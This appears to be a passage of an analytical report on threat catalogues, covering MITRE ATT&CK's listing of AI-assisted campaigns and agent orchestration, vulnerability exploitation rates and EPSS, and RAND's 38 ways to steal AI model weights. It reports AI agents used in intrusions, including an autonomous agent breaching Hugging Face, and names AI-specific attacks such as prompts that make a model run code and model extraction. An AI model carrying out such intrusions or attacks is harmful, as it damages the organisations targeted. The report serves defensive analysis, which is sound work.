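Version 20 did add a second campaign of that kind, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. It appears to be the one described in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by Dragos, an industrial security company. Dragos reports that an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to break into 11 government organisations and a water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. Without being prompted about industrial systems, the AI identified that the utility's office network was next to the one that controlled its equipment. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted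 Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), a record dated 7 May, the attacker tried and failed to enter the control network.

### From first report to listing

The table compares the date of the earliest source for each item with the date MITRE listed it. For the techniques in version 19, the source is the earliest one MITRE cites. Earlier reports may exist, so the true waits may have been longer.

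| Item | Earliest dated source | Listed in ATT&CK | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 campaign | November 2025 | 28 April 2026 | 5 months |
| Mexican government campaign | May 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 5 months |
| LAMEHUG malware | July 2025 | 28 April 2026 | 9 months |
| Invisible characters | January 2025 | 28 April 2026 | 15 months |
| Query Public AI Services | February 2024 | 28 April 2026 | 26 months |
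| Indirect Prompt Injection | November 2023 (demonstration) | 13 October 2026 | 34 months |
| Audio and video content | 2022 | 28 April 2026 | More than 3 years |
| Orchestration by an AI agent | November 2025 | No entry in version 19; none announced in version 20 | 11 months by version 20 |

The table excludes Written Content because attackers forged letters long before 2025, the date of the earliest source in that entry. It excludes Social Engineering for a similar reason.

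The two campaigns and the malware reached the list within nine months, while the new techniques took more than a year. There are too few cases for a reliable average, but the difference makes sense. To add a campaign, MITRE's editors need a report they trust and existing techniques to attach to it. To add a technique, they must also decide that the behaviour differs enough from everything already on the list.

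### Behaviour and tools

According to Positive Technologies, MITRE does not give AI its own set of entries because it prefers to describe what attackers do rather than the tools they use, and AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. Hermes Codex similarly reports MITRE's view that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack but not its aims.

This is good advice for much detection work. If an intruder signs in with a stolen password, the record may look the same whether a person or Claude entered it, and an existing alarm can catch both. A list organised by tool would also need revising each time attackers switched to another model. Generate Content follows the principle well, because it applies to a forged letter whether the attacker wrote it, paid someone to write it or used AI.

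SQL injection failed to get its own ATT&CK entry partly because its variants did not call for different defences. By that test, the case for the Query Public AI Services entry looks weak. An attacker who gets names and addresses from an AI service could find the same ones by searching websites, which another ATT&CK technique already covered. MITRE also concedes that much of this activity takes place outside the victim's view and that preventive controls cannot easily stop it.

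The case for orchestration is stronger. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports that attackers who use AI agent frameworks give up stealth for speed, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies have issued advice on defending against them. If a company's analysts review overnight alerts at nine in the morning, they may be in time to stop a careful intruder who takes weeks, but too late to stop an agent that finishes before dawn. The company would need a quicker response even if every action the agent took matched an existing technique.

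### Where the gap came from

The evidence rule explains little of the delay in covering orchestration. A public account of a real attack existed from November 2025, and MITRE trusted it enough to build a campaign profile on it. The editors might reasonably have wanted more than one case, especially since the account came from the company whose product the attackers had used. More cases have since appeared. In *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, Jones (2026) reports that attackers have been using Artex, an AI agent tool for testing security, to speed up their operations. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers the first five AI-agent attacks that Switzerland has confirmed, four of which succeeded.

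The evidence rule may have mattered more for indirect prompt injection. The 2023 research was a demonstration, so MITRE could have listed the technique then only if it judged that attackers were likely to adopt it.

The release cycle explains most of the wait for the GTG-1002 campaign. *What is new in the MITRE ATT&CK v18 Update*, by the blogger ogwilliam, dates version 18 to 28 October 2025, about two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, and the campaign appeared in the next main release. The cycle explains little of the wait for Query Public AI Services, because MITRE retrieved the Microsoft report in March 2024 but did not create the entry until 25 March 2026, after four main releases had passed. The entry then waited five weeks for the next release.

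Orchestration most likely has no entry because of what MITRE chooses to count as a technique. It doesn't belong to any single tactic, since GTG-1002's operation covered 13 of them. MITRE could file it under several, but if it appeared under nearly all of them, a defender would learn little from the entry about what the attacker was trying to do at any moment.

Guru and colleagues suggest new categories that cut across the existing ones, and say that Anthropic and MITRE are discussing how ATT&CK could cover this behaviour. MITRE announced no such category in its notes for version 20, which has as many Enterprise tactics as version 19. MITRE could make a smaller change by adding agent frameworks such as Artex to ATT&CK's software list. Readers could then see which techniques each framework automates, though not how much of a particular attack it ran without human help. Monthly releases would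 have brought the GTG-1002 campaign into ATT&CK sooner, but an entry for orchestration would still have had to wait until the editors decided where it belonged.

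## How often listed software vulnerabilities are exploited

When MITRE's editors consider a technique that only researchers have used, they have to guess whether attackers will adopt it. For software vulnerabilities, there are large public records of both possible and real attacks, so we can measure how often a possible attack becomes a real one. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its owner did not intend, such as signing in without a password. Exploiting a vulnerability means using the flaw to do such a thing.

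### The CVE list and the exploited-vulnerabilities catalog

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. MITRE runs the list, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an authorised organisation, such as the software's maker or a research group, adds a vulnerability by reserving a number and publishing a record with a description and at least one public reference. The record doesn't need any evidence of an attack. A record found to be invalid stays on the list with the label "Rejected".

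CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number and there is reliable evidence that someone has actively exploited it in the wild. There must also be a clear action for the affected organisation to take, such as installing a vendor update or, if none exists, removing the product.

CISA counts failed attempts as active exploitation, including attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders, so a flaw can enter the catalog without a real victim. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and proofs of concept do not count. CISA accepts that publishing a proof of concept can make an attack more likely, but says it does not show that anyone has exploited the flaw or will. This standard is stricter than ATT&CK's rule for unreported techniques.

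The third criterion is that every entry should tell defenders what to do. CISA's requirement here is unrelated to evidence, so the catalog could omit a flaw that attackers are using if nobody knows how to deal with it.

CISA's KEV catalog had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. Vectra AI's *CVE explained* gives a total of over 308,000 entries in the CVE list after 2025, and the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* add about 109,000 for 2026 up to 5 December. The catalog covers about 0.4% of the resulting total of about 417,000.

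The CVE list is an imperfect count of flaws. According to jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026), the commercial database VulnDB holds more than 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE number, and at least 4,000 of the CVEs published in 2025 were not distinct vulnerabilities.

### What share attackers use

Estimates for the roughly 48,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 differ by a factor of more than five.

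| Source of the count | 2025 flaws with evidence of exploitation | Share of 48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's threat researchers | 127 | 0.3% |
| VulnCheck, a security company | About 422 | 0.9% |
| Michael Roytman of Empirical Security | About 700 | 1.5% |

*Google* (Greig, 2026) gives the first figure. The second comes from VulnCheck, which found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025. Of these, 47.7% had CVE numbers from that year. Roytman gave the third figure in an interview that longform.social reposted.

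Automated sensors give a much higher estimate. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of attackers exploiting about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, including old ones, when about 239,000 had severity scores. That is about 5% in a single month, so the share that attackers have ever tried to exploit must be at least that high. Older estimates are lower. CISA's *BOD 22-01* gives less than 4%, and *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) cites a figure of 2%.

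The estimates differ partly because they count different things. VulnCheck relies heavily on published reports, and its *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) credits 118 sources with being first to report an exploited flaw that year. Empirical Security gets most of its evidence from network sensors, which can record automated attempts that nobody would bother to write up, many of which probably fail. The company claims to capture only observable exploits. Both methods could miss an attacker who quietly uses a flaw against one victim.

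All the 2025 figures will also rise, because attackers sometimes take years to use a flaw, or defenders take years to notice. For example, CISA added two flaws from 2015 to its catalog in August 2026 (compliancehub.wiki, 2026). For a flaw disclosed in the past year or so, about 1% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that someone has publicly reported its exploitation, but not of the chance that anyone ever tries to exploit it.

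Proof-of-concept code is a weak guide to which flaws attackers will choose. According to *Expected Exploitability*, a 2021 report on predicting exploits, Allodi and Massacci found that publication in a well-known archive of exploit code did not reliably indicate real attacks. CIO Dive reports that VulnCheck tracked exploit code for about 10,500 CVEs in 2025, though much of the AI-generated code did not work. Attackers also exploit flaws that have no public code, and VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities used by ransomware groups still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

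### Predicting exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a given flaw, which offers a middle course between listing every flaw and waiting for an attack. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the system with a prediction covering the first twelve months after disclosure. The prediction now covers the next 30 days, and a statistical model updates the score for each published CVE daily.

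*The EPSS Model*, by FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes the scores, explains how they are calculated. The developers collect information about each vulnerability and daily evidence of exploitation, then train a model to find the relationship between them. The first version used 16 variables and fitted in a spreadsheet, while the third used about 1,500. A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of observed exploitation in the next 30 days. The score does not measure how much damage an attack would do.

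The developers test the model by comparing its scores with later exploitation. In Empirical Security's *EPSS*, for example, they took the scores from 1 February 2025 and recorded which flaws attackers exploited over the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares the fourth version with the fifth, released in June 2026, on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The fourth version scored 0.514 and the fifth 0.633.

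*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), an outside test of EPSS, was less favourable. It found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalog had ever scored above 0.5 before they were added. This suggests that high scores often come after attacks have begun, though EPSS could still be useful because defenders can act on much lower scores. Even among flaws already in the catalog, about a quarter scored below 0.1 in September 2026, according to GCVE's *KEV catalogs*.

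CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, has criticised EPSS for having an opaque process and for depending on donated data that could disappear. Readers can check whether the predictions came true, but they can't check exactly how the model made them.

### Coverage and efficiency

A company that cannot fix every flaw needs a policy for choosing which to fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) judges such policies by two measures:

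- Coverage is the number of exploited flaws that the policy fixes, divided by the number of all exploited flaws. If attackers exploit 100 flaws and the company fixed 40 of them, coverage is 40%.
- Efficiency is the number of exploited flaws that the policy fixes, divided by the number of all flaws it fixes. If the company fixes 100 flaws and attackers exploit 60 of them, efficiency is 60%.

Low coverage corresponds to a threat list that is missing entries, and low efficiency corresponds to a list that contains useless entries. A company can always reach 100% coverage by fixing every vulnerability, but its efficiency will then be very low.

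Empirical Security compared two policies using the fourth version of EPSS. One was to fix every flaw that scored 7 or more out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades severity. The other was to fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores, stopping when coverage was about the same. The company published percentages, and applying them to the 239,000 scored flaws gives these approximate numbers:

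| Policy | Flaws fixed | Of these, exploited within 30 days | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 121,000 | 7,000 | 75% | 6% |
| Highest EPSS scores | 14,000 | 7,000 | About 75% | 47% |

The second policy requires over 100,000 fewer fixes than the first and protects against about as many exploited flaws. Each policy misses a quarter of the exploited flaws, or about 2,500. No company runs every product on the CVE list, so a company's own numbers would be far smaller and its percentages might differ. Empirical Security also helps build EPSS and sells services based on it, and it tested the model against the same kind of sensor data used to train it.

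Fixing only the flaws in CISA's catalog would be efficient, but by this measure it would miss most of the flaws that attackers exploit. Even if all 1,814 entries were among the 12,000 flaws that attackers exploit in a month, they would make up only 15% of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CISA, because the sensors count many attempts that may have harmed nobody.

### The first victims

One objection to waiting for evidence of exploitation is that someone must be attacked first. CISA's catalog can also lag behind other public evidence. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that in most cases the company found signs of exploitation before CISA listed the flaw, sometimes years before.

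VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how long defenders had between a CVE's publication and the earliest evidence of its exploitation.

| Time from publication to exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited by the day of publication | 254 (29%) | 114 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
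| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| CVE not yet published | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

A company that immediately fixed everything on the CVE list might still have been too late for the flaws in the first row. The first victims needed defences that don't depend on knowing about the flaw, such as keeping the affected machine off the public internet. The objection applies best to the second row, where a company that waited for evidence would have lost days or weeks. Attackers first used most of the flaws (about 62% in 2025 and 61% in the first half of 2026) more than a month after publication, and ordinary monthly updates would usually have been soon enough for those.

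A common argument is that no organisation can fix every vulnerability. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Microsoft's October 2026 release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, one of which attackers had exploited. The number of flaws overstates the work, since one update can fix hundreds. Still, someone has to test each update and may have to interrupt a service to install it. A company that treats every flaw as urgent will take longer to reach the dangerous ones.

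CISA (2026) now treats evidence of exploitation as one of several factors in deciding which flaws to fix first. In June 2026, it ordered US federal agencies to set priorities according to whether a system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. Agencies may defer lower-risk fixes. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the update, which helps to find the first victims but comes too late to protect them.

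### AI-assisted discovery

AI has made it much easier to find flaws. Epoch AI counts 4,275 new CVEs in January 2026 and 17,223 in November. The count jumped sharply around April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. Exploitation has grown more slowly. According to Hinton, researchers at Cisco Talos found that published CVEs rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's catalog rose 37%. They expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

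So far, attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI helped find. VulnCheck attributes 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 1.3% of them, or about 14. It also examined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. The project had produced more than 23,000 findings but 126 published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited. Most of these flaws are new, so the share exploited may rise.

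Some vulnerabilities are exploited within days of disclosure, even though the average rate of exploitation is low. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, and Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after an update, which reveals what the update fixed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build an exploit for a flaw unknown to the vendor in May 2026, although the criminals' mistakes probably spoiled the attack.

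The evidence on whether exploitation is getting faster is mixed. The median time from a CVE's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the number of flaws attackers exploited within 31 days stayed near 200, in line with earlier years. The number of flaws that need attention within a month has therefore not grown much, although defenders have many more to sort through.

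### From flaws to techniques

The exploitation rate of about 1% for vulnerabilities is a poor estimate of the share of unrecorded attacks on a forward-looking list that will ever happen, because a technique may work against thousands of products and a vulnerability is one flaw in one product. Attackers can ignore most flaws because they need only one that works. If each of 300 similar flaws had an independent 1% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one would be 95%.

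*Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* estimated how likely different kinds of coding error are to be exploited. These kinds are broader than single flaws but narrower than most attack techniques. About half of the kinds it examined had at least a 90% chance of being exploited in any 30-day period.

A technique also usually remains usable after an update removes a vulnerability, because an attacker can try it on another faulty web server. RAND's vectors differ even more from the entries on the CVE list, since they include bribery, which software updates can't prevent. No one could train a version of EPSS for the theft of model weights, because EPSS is trained on thousands of exploited flaws every month and RAND counted at most two irreversible leaks of leading models.

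## How RAND built its list of 38 ways to steal model weights

RAND (2024) had few thefts to learn from, so it relied mainly on people who attack or defend computer systems for a living. It interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government national security specialists, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies, and two specialised in insider threats. Almost half the experts therefore worked for companies that would have to pay for any defences RAND recommended, though they also knew best how those companies store and use their weights.

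The researchers also read academic papers, security companies' reports, government documents and press coverage, mainly to find evidence for what they wrote. They drew on ATT&CK and ATLAS but structured their list differently so that people outside the security industry could follow it.

### Three ways onto the list

RAND collected suggestions from the literature and the experts, then looked for evidence that each attack had worked against a real digital system. A vector got onto the final list if it met any one of these conditions:

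- RAND found evidence that someone had carried out the attack successfully in the real world.
- Most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it was nascent but likely. RAND used this condition for several attacks that are specific to AI.
- Several experts testified that real attackers had used the method, although the evidence was not public. RAND used this condition for a few advanced methods that some states use.

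MITRE's editors weigh similar evidence for ATT&CK, including confidential reports and forecasts, but they decide what to include themselves. RAND counted the opinions of only those experts who commented on a given vector, so the count could be small. If five people commented, three could be enough to list an attack that nobody had seen. RAND doesn't mark which condition each entry met, so readers have to infer it from the examples in the appendix.

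A vector also had to be relevant to stealing weights. RAND left out training data poisoning, for example, because it is less likely to be part of such a theft. The researchers do not present the list as complete, and they assume that capable states have methods unknown to the experts they consulted.

### The evidence for each category

RAND divides the 38 attack vectors into nine categories. The table sorts the vectors by the strongest example that RAND's appendix gives under each vector's own heading. "Documented use" means a real attacker used the method against a real target of any kind.

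| Category | Vectors | Documented use | Allegation or inference | Demonstration only | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromising passwords and other credentials | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Eavesdropping, side channels and isolated networks | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
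| Physical access | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Supply chains | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human intelligence (spying through people) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 29 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Some attacks that sound far-fetched have documented cases. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners at a Japanese bank's London office installed devices that record typing. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

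Three vectors rest on allegations or inference. The first is access at scale to zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. RAND cites a Chinese law that requires people to report such flaws to the state before telling the vendor, along with reports that China exploits them. It infers that the Chinese government knows of most flaws reported from China before they are fixed. The second is extortion, where the evidence includes an accusation that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers. The third is organisational leverage, which RAND describes as an investor gaining leverage over a company and using it to demand access. Its example, a US accusation that Huawei stole trade secrets through ordinary business dealings, only loosely fits that description.

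RAND lists only demonstrations as evidence for five vectors. One is breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, which an attacker might do by freezing memory chips with liquid nitrogen or firing a laser at a transistor. RAND names no victim of these methods. The other four are specific to AI: flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that make a model run code, model extraction and model distillation. RAND had better evidence for the software flaws than it lists under that heading. It cites attackers who exploited flaws in Ray, a program that many AI companies use, but files the case under supply-chain compromise.

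Model extraction means working out a model's weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary customer access. RAND adds an analogy from mobile phones, where attackers could recover a secret key by repeatedly querying an algorithm whose designers had tried to prevent this. The analogy is weak on scale, because the phone key was 128 bits long and one terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits.

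RAND's evidence fits the attack route least well for organisationally approved access, in which a company's leaders secretly agree to let an outsider in, perhaps for money. The only example is Carnivore, a wiretapping tool that the FBI used with court authorisation. Carnivore shows that outsiders can get lawful access to private data, but not that anyone has bribed a company's leaders to provide it.

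RAND states that attackers have used the "vast majority" of its vectors in real-world environments. By this count, the share is 76%, or 84% with allegations included. The claim is reasonable for the list as a whole but not for its new part, the AI-specific category. Only one of the five vectors in that category has at least an allegation of real use, compared with 31 of the other 33.

### Evidence from other targets

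None of these examples is a theft of a leading model's complete weights. In RAND's example of an armed break-in, robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data facility and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars.

How well evidence from attacks on other targets applies to weight theft depends on the method. An AI company's employees can fall for a phishing email much as a bank's employees can, so the evidence for phishing applies almost unchanged. The evidence for side channels is less applicable. The CIA once used microphones below an Egyptian embassy to pick up signals from a cipher machine, but that required far less information than a model's weights contain. RAND notes that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel. An attacker could instead use one to steal the key that decrypts the weights.

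RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if it does not reach them. This definition makes evidence from other targets more relevant, but it also means a list of feasible steps does not establish that a whole theft is feasible. If a theft required four steps, each with an even chance of working, it would succeed about 6% of the time. RAND does not consider chains of attacks in its analysis of individual vectors, though its experts considered them when they advised on defences.

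### How an entry becomes a requirement

RAND then estimated who could carry out each attack. It divided attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in their later study. Each class has a matching security level (SL) meant to stop it.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
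| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with state resources | $1 billion | SL5 |

Experts scored the feasibility of each vector for each class from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. For attacks designed to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. They also considered whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

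RAND showed the experts draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so each final score is RAND's judgement of where the experts' opinions centred. RAND disregarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as that a class of attackers could not do something it had already done. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so a score that drew no comment may have had wide support or received little attention.

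RAND requires defences against an attack from the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scores above 1. If an attack scored 1 for the three weakest classes, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, defences against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and RAND warns that many companies may not have considered them.

This threshold is low, and the difference between a 1 and a 2 may be due to rounding. A low threshold is easier to defend when several groups might try to steal the weights and a single theft is irreversible. If ten independent operations each had a one in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65%.

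The defences build up from one security level to the next. For side-channel attacks, RAND calls for protection at SL4 against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that read a device's emissions. At SL5, it adds stronger measures, such as injecting noise into the signals and making the model take the same time to answer every query. RAND also sets requirements that do not come from any one vector, such as four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, in case some of them fail.

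RAND says it intends the levels as a guide for security teams, not a complete standard. In 2024, it judged that no company could yet achieve SL5. It designed the levels to fit the voluntary policies in which AI companies promise stronger protection for more dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI published such policies in 2023, but without concrete plans for security measures. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities.

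### Where the experts disagreed

On attacks, the experts disagreed most about side channels and access to zero-days at scale. They agreed more about what the three weaker classes of attackers could do than about what the two strongest, OC4 and OC5, could do. Their opinions on model extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain and that insiders were a serious risk.

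An average hides this kind of disagreement. If five experts score an attack 1 and five score it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had scored it 3. If eight score it 1 and two score it 5, the average is 1.8, which rounds to 2 and leads to a requirement. RAND did not calculate its scores this strictly, but any rule with a threshold this low gives a worried minority a lot of weight.

The experts' opinions about defences diverged in the same way. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and argued over details of SL3. At the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that accepted either view would have little reason to pay for SL5.

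The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a company could not protect the weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They were similarly divided over limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought this would be very effective and would hardly affect legitimate work, while critics expected it to be ineffective and to disrupt legitimate work.

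In the later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that opinions on advanced physical defences varied with experts' professional backgrounds. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that the others don't, and they may also favour these defences because they are used to working with them.

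### What silence proves

RAND's warning that detected operations understate what states can do holds better for some methods than for others, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a state uses a method n times, and each use has an independent probability r of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is (1 − r)^n. The table's figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real value of r.

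| Chance that each use becomes public | Silence after 10 uses | Silence after 50 uses | Silence after 200 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If each use of a method has a 5% chance of becoming known, hearing of none is weak evidence that a state hasn't used the method ten times and fairly strong evidence that it hasn't used it 50 times. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that a state has used a method ten times and that it has never used it. Hearing of no uses should lower the probability of use only from 50% to 37%. If the analyst were instead comparing 50 uses with none, the probability should fall to 7%.

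RAND's argument is therefore strongest for OC5, the few operations that the most capable states prioritise, because a method reserved for those operations might stay secret for decades. The argument is weaker for OC4, because the most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year, and a method they used routinely would probably be discovered.

The calculation assumes that each use has the same chance of exposure, so it probably overstates how informative a lack of known cases is. Some methods may leave no trace that anyone would recognise. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of never being exposed, however often a state uses it, and otherwise has a 10% chance of exposure with each use. The average chance of exposure per use is still 5%, but the chance that 50 uses all go unexposed rises from 8% to about 50%.

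Flaws and attack methods can also stay secret for years. RAND cites its own 2017 finding that outsiders took a median of five years to discover a zero-day after an exploit developer had found it. Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers, stayed secret even longer. IBM had discovered it by 1974, when the US National Security Agency already knew of it, but the public learned of it only in the late 1980s. Two years without reports of a new method would therefore be weak evidence that nobody uses it.

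But there would also be no reports if nobody had ever used the method. The calculation shows that missing reports should not rule an attack out, but it gives no reason to add the attack to a list. RAND needs other evidence to list an attack, and for a few vectors that evidence is private testimony.

The main objection to such testimony is that readers cannot check it. Secrecy rules may prevent a witness from describing the case, so even RAND's researchers may hear little more than that it happened. If several witnesses learned of it from the same briefing, their agreement adds little evidence. A witness may also have misunderstood an operation, or have a professional interest in making the threat sound serious.

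Even public testimony can remain unconfirmed. RAND's examples of malware that communicates with isolated computers include badBIOS, which a security researcher reported in 2013 and nobody has independently confirmed. The entry doesn't depend on badBIOS, because RAND also cites a study of 17 sets of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. An entry based only on private testimony would have no study like this to support it.

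Requiring several witnesses helps if they learned of the attack independently. Their testimony is also more persuasive when the method resembles one already on record. After Edward Snowden's leaks, for example, a claim that an intelligence agency had secretly weakened an encryption product needed less support than before.

### Weight leaks and thefts on public record

Both leaks that RAND counts happened after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders, and neither required sophisticated hacking. Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and somebody posted the weights online about a week after Meta announced the model. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer leaked his company's model.

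More recently, hackers twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, which provides AI tools to more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The company discovered the first intrusion on 6 October 2026. On 24 October, the hackers got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider that hosted those machines.

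Fireworks initially found no unauthorised access to customers' models, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*. In November, the company disclosed that the hackers had reached some customers' datasets and model weights. 林 describes the weights as incomplete, whereas 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes them as unfinished. The difference matters because part of a model may be useless without the rest, while a model partway through training might already run. The hackers may not have wanted the weights, since both reports connect the attack to a criminal trade in stolen access to AI models, in which the victim pays for the computing power.

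A serious intrusion at an AI company does not necessarily involve weight theft. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and several credentials. Stolen credentials can help an attacker reach weights later, but their theft is not evidence that the attacker did so.

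RAND also counts distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies have accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The new model has its own weights, so a strict list of weight thefts would exclude these cases.

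None of these cases is a confirmed state theft of weights that a leading company was trying to keep secret. A list based only on them would have about three entries: leaks by outsiders who had legitimate copies, break-ins through suppliers and, on RAND's broader definition, distillation. It would omit phishing, bribery and zero-days, which attackers have used for years to steal other secrets. ATT&CK accepts evidence of a technique's use against any suitable victim, and by that standard most of RAND's list is also based on observation.

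### Keeping the list current

RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final one in 2024. It revised the final report in June 2024, adding acknowledgements, correcting the formatting and making one addition to the appendix of evidence. These small changes do not amount to a regular process for updating the list, like the one MITRE has for ATT&CK.

The feasibility scores will probably become outdated sooner than the vectors. Bribery will still be possible in ten years, but a score estimates what an attacker can do at the time of scoring, and RAND warns that some scores could change substantially. RAND defines its attacker classes by people, time and money, so OC1 is still an amateur with $1,000 and a few days. That amateur can now get help from AI agents that did not exist when the experts scored OC1.

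RAND's closest thing to a new edition, published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on 20 July 2026, covers a different asset. It lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. An insight can be much smaller than a set of weights, so a researcher might give one away in conversation at a conference, or a spy might photograph one on a whiteboard.

Their admission test has five parts. They ask whether a vector:

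- directly helps an attacker get or learn insights;
- is feasible, or has empirical evidence to support its feasibility;
- requires different defences from other vectors;
- differs from the vectors on the 2024 list, or needs changing to apply to insights; and
- is something that security professionals can clearly tell apart from the rest.

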